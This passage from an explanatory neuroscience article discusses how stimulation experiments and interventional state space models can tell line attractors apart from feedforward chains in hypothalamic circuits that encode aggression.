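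| Integrator's prediction | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A shift along the line persists | Stimulation along the line | Activity persisted |
| Later inputs add to the total | Repeated pulses along the line | The network integrated the pulses |
| A displacement off the line fades | Brief stimulation off the line | The state quickly returned to the line |
| The output follows the position | None | Unknown |

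The stimulation off the line is a valuable control for the slowness of the calcium indicator. Calcium signals outlast the activity that causes them, so a slow indicator could make any response look persistent. But the signal from the same indicator returned quickly after stimulation off the line, so slowness can't account for the difference between the two directions.

Whether a larger shift along the line makes a mouse attack sooner or more fiercely remains an open question because, as The Transmitter notes, the head-fixed mice could not attack. In trained-network terms, the experiment tested the memory but not the readout. A behavioural test would move the state to several positions in freely moving mice and measure whether aggression changes in proportion. In a 2025 review, *The neural computation of affective internal states in the hypothalamus*, Nair, Vinograd and colleagues still write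 only that line attractors "may" encode the intensity and duration of such states.

The stimulation adds to existing activity, as an input does, unlike a position patch. The experiment therefore shows that the circuit accumulates pulses, but it does not show that two pulse histories with the same total leave the circuit in interchangeable states.

### Could a chain respond in the same way?

Persistent activity after stimulation does not by itself rule out a feedforward chain. The table below compares an exact line attractor with a plain chain, each with 500 units. At time 0, stimulation sets some units to an activity of 1 and the rest to 0. Each entry is the later activity of the chain's last unit, or of any unit in the line attractor, where all units are equivalent.

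| Circuit | Stimulated units | After 10$\tau$ | After 100$\tau$ | After 500$\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line attractor | All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chain | All | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Line attractor | Any 25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chain | Last 25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain | First 25 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |

Stimulating all the units makes the two circuits look the same for at least $100\tau$. Stimulating only a few distinguishes them, because the line attractor spreads the activity evenly and then holds it, while in the chain the activity moves from stage to stage and eventually leaves. Stimulating only the chain's last stage would produce the quick decay expected when activity is pushed off a line attractor. Qian and colleagues leave open how precisely an experimenter has to target the stimulation to tell the two circuits apart.

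Other results of Vinograd and colleagues favour recurrent connections. When they stimulated single cells, they found selective functional connections among the neurons that contribute to the line. Mice with stronger connections among these neurons had more stable line attractors. This is a correlation across animals, but it would be expected if the neurons sustain each other's activity. Neurons that excite each other in both directions can't form a simple chain, so the direction of the connections matters.

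The group's network models reproduced the data best with dense connections among these neurons and slow neurotransmission. Slow transmission makes a line attractor more plausible because the weights need less precise tuning. To hold a value with a time constant of 100 seconds, a network needs an eigenvalue of 0.999 if $\tau$ is 0.1 seconds, but only 0.9 if $\tau$ is 10 seconds. But slow transmission also makes a chain more plausible, since a memory of about 100 seconds would take 1,000 stages with the shorter $\tau$ and only ten with the longer one.

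### Designing the interventions

If perturbations are to decide between mechanisms, it helps to know how many are needed and of what kind. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) study this in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*. A state space model describes recordings as the product of a few hidden variables $x_t$ that follow their own dynamics. The interventional version adds the stimulation $u_t$:

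$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $g$ is the learned dynamics, $\varepsilon_t$ is noise, and $B$ is the learned map from stimulation to hidden variables. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for variables that the stimulation affects and 1 for the others. A stimulated variable therefore no longer depends on the past and takes the value $Bu_t$ plus noise. This is an intervention in the causal modelling sense and is close to what a position patch does.

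Tolle and colleagues prove that such interventions determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point. The proof requires, among other conditions, that for every pair of variables some intervention affects one but not the other. Interventions that meet these conditions would remove the ambiguity in the choice of axes on a plane attractor.

They simulated three accounts of decision-making. In each, evidence moved a state, which then decayed to a single point, stayed on a line attractor, or fell into one of two wells. Each system had two hidden variables and ten recorded signals. When the training data included interventions, a linear model recovered the point and the line but merged the two wells into one fixed point. A non-linear model recovered all three systems.

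They then varied the stimulation in the two-well system. As the number of interventions increased from zero to about 600, the correlation between the recovered and true hidden variables rose from near chance to nearly perfect. With the same number of pulses, varied amplitudes worked much better than a constant amplitude, with an effect of 1.86 standard deviations, though this does not show that stronger pulses are better. Irregular timing also helped, by 0.71 standard deviations. They repeated the experiment on a line attractor and found the same trends.

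A good fit again did not guarantee that a model had the right dynamics, because even models with the wrong dynamics reconstructed the recorded signals almost perfectly. A model's accuracy in predicting a whole trial from its initial state and the stimulation alone was a much better indicator.

One assumption that limits what these results imply for the hypothalamus is that the interventions override the stimulated variable. Recovery was poor when stimulation in the two-well system only added to the current state, and activating neurons with light is probably closer to this case. Tolle and colleagues suggest that silencing neurons with light might come closer to an override.

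The theory also requires the recorded signals to determine all the hidden variables. A recording of 25 units from a 500-stage chain does not meet this condition, so the proof does not rule out the false line attractors that Qian and colleagues describe. An experimenter could still fit both a line attractor and a long chain to the same recordings, search for the stimulation pattern for which the two models' predictions differ most, and apply that pattern to the animal.
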